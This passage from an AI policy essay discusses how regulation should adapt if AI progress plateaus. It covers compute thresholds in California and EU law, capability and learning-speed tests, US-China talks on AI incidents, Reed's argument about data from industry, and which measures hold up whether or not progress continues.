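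Amodei answers the first point by saying that his rules cover only companies at or near the frontier. That works while the frontier is moving, because most companies are well behind it. At a plateau, followers would catch up, and after a year or two dozens of companies might count as near the frontier. Sacks would be right about the burden on small firms if the law covered them all, but exempting them would leave out models just as dangerous as the regulated ones. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making duties depend on what a model can do and who can use it. A small company that adapts an existing model to process invoices could then face hardly any rules, while one that trains a model with strong hacking abilities would face many.

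His objection to queues weakens at a plateau. A three-month delay hurts a company a lot if competitors release a much better model in the meantime, but much less if the new model is only 10% cheaper to run. The objection about China would still matter to anyone who thought the plateau was about to end.

### Would the rules notice a new paradigm?

Several laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. California's threshold is 10^26 calculations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risks. These thresholds suit language models, which have needed enormous training runs to become dangerous.

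The computing thresholds in current rules might not suit a new method that succeeds today's. If that method needed only the 3 × 10^23 calculations estimated earlier for a human lifetime, its training run would be about 300 times too small for California's threshold and about 30 times too small for the EU's. A run 1,000 times larger would exceed both.

A large company would probably cross the threshold of 10^26 calculations soon after it began to scale up the method. The data centre with 500,000 chips described earlier would reach it in just over two days, so the rule would take effect only after the decisive training run had begun, and a regulator would have very little warning. A small laboratory might never reach the threshold. The main duties in California's law also apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. And the law defines the models it covers partly as those trained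 on a broad set of data, so it may not cover a system that learns mostly from its own experience.

Rules based on known capabilities have a different weakness. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's June 2026 proposal would require tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A language model usually becomes moderately good at the tested tasks before it becomes dangerous, so the tests give some warning. If Byrnes is right, an early version of a brain-like system would do badly at all these tasks until shortly before it surpassed people, so the tests would give regulators little warning.

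The tests suggested earlier, which measure how quickly a system learns an invented field, would work better here. If a new system needed 100 practice tasks where the best existing models need 10,000, the company should have to report the system to the regulator before training it on thousands of chips, even if it knew no chemistry and wrote poor code.

Even this rule would work only for groups that followed it. Chan and colleagues recommend closer oversight of data centres that do automated research, including ways to pause specific workloads. That could stop a company from scaling up a new method, but it would not detect a university project using ten rented chips. Governments might learn about such a project only if someone involved told them, so protecting whistleblowers and providing a clear place to report unexpected results could matter more than another compute threshold.

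### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), the US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

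A plateau could make a fuller agreement easier to reach. While progress is fast, the leading country fears losing its advantage, and China fears that a limit would keep it behind. If neither can improve its models much, and China's have nearly caught up, both give up less by accepting a limit. They could use the time to test the incident channel, agree on what counts as an incident and develop ways to check each other's large data centres.

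But an agreement reached during a plateau might cover the wrong thing. Inspectors can find a one-gigawatt data centre from its power supply and cooling, but they would have much more trouble finding a small team with a new learning method, and that team's government would have a strong reason to keep quiet. At least one clause should deal with the end of the plateau, for example by requiring each country to tell the other before it scales up a system that learns unfamiliar work much faster than existing ones. Neither side could fully verify such a promise, but having discussed it would make a sudden discovery less likely to cause panic. Chan and colleagues also recommend war games, in which officials could practise discussing such a discovery.

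### Should governments look outside the laboratories?

Reed writes that policymakers' growing interest in automated research and internal use of models "may well be misplaced". He expects most new skills to come from practice in the real economy, so he thinks the next stage of progress will depend on finding customers, putting AI to work and collecting the results.

Hospitals, manufacturers and armies would then have more bargaining power than they realise. He thinks Ukraine already uses its data from the war, and that Europe is unlikely to build superintelligence itself but has plenty of data from its science and industry. A European hospital group, for instance, could sell an AI company ten years of treatment records for a single payment. It could instead license them for a limited period, keep a share of the income and require the company to report how well the resulting system performs.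 Licensing would let the hospitals, and possibly regulators, keep track of what the AI could do.

Reed thinks AI companies might take over whole industries, and he also wants people to consider in advance when that would be desirable. Competition authorities usually look at prices and market share. They might also have to ask whether buying a chain of law firms would give an AI company records that no competitor could obtain.

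If missing data causes the plateau, as Reed's argument suggests, this advice is good, and a government could partly track the plateau's end through contracts and company purchases. If the learning method itself is the limit, better data would add new skills one by one without producing general intelligence. The plateau would then end because of work inside a laboratory, which a government that had followed only Reed's advice would not be monitoring.

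His case against focusing on internal research is therefore weaker than his case for paying attention to data. He accepts that AI companies have the data to automate their own work, so even on his account the research could speed up greatly without outsiders noticing. Reports on that research would take little effort and would help outsiders check whether he was right. A government could still set terms for the use of public data as well.

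### Choosing without knowing how long it will last

Some measures are worth taking because they work quickly and would help whether there is fast progress, a plateau or a new paradigm. These include reports from inside companies, embedded evaluators, whistleblower protection, the incident channel between the United States and China, and tests of learning speed. If no plateau came, those tests would show that current models were becoming more general.

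Chan and colleagues' third priority, preparing society for the effects of much stronger AI, is also worthwhile in every case, but much of it takes years. It includes emergency plans, medical defences against engineered diseases, legal limits on how governments use AI, and AI tools good enough for courts, journalists and other citizens to detect unlawful uses. A plateau would let governments finish more of this work, but they could lose the first year if they waited for proof of a plateau before starting.

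Their second priority, steering, is more mixed. Limits on how fast capabilities may grow would matter now and at the end of a plateau, but hardly at all during it. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse the power to set such limits by slowing every company except one it favours. A plateau would give courts and legislatures time to set rules for using this power before an emergency. Governments could also use prizes or free computing time to support safety research that companies neglect, especially on problems that don't depend on language models.

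Other measures make sense only if the technology stays much the same for several years. Insurers need a long record of claims to set a fair price for cover against an AI agent's mistakes. Standards bodies can spend three years deciding how an AI system should handle medical records, and a university might need five to redesign a degree around tasks AI does badly. If general ability keeps rising at its 2026 pace, this work could be out of date before anyone uses it.

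Governments could prepare for this second group without committing to a forecast. A safety agency might offer three-year certificates for AI systems in hospitals once several companies' best models had gone a year without improving on new tests. A certificate could lapse as soon as a company replaced the certified system with one that learned unfamiliar work much faster.
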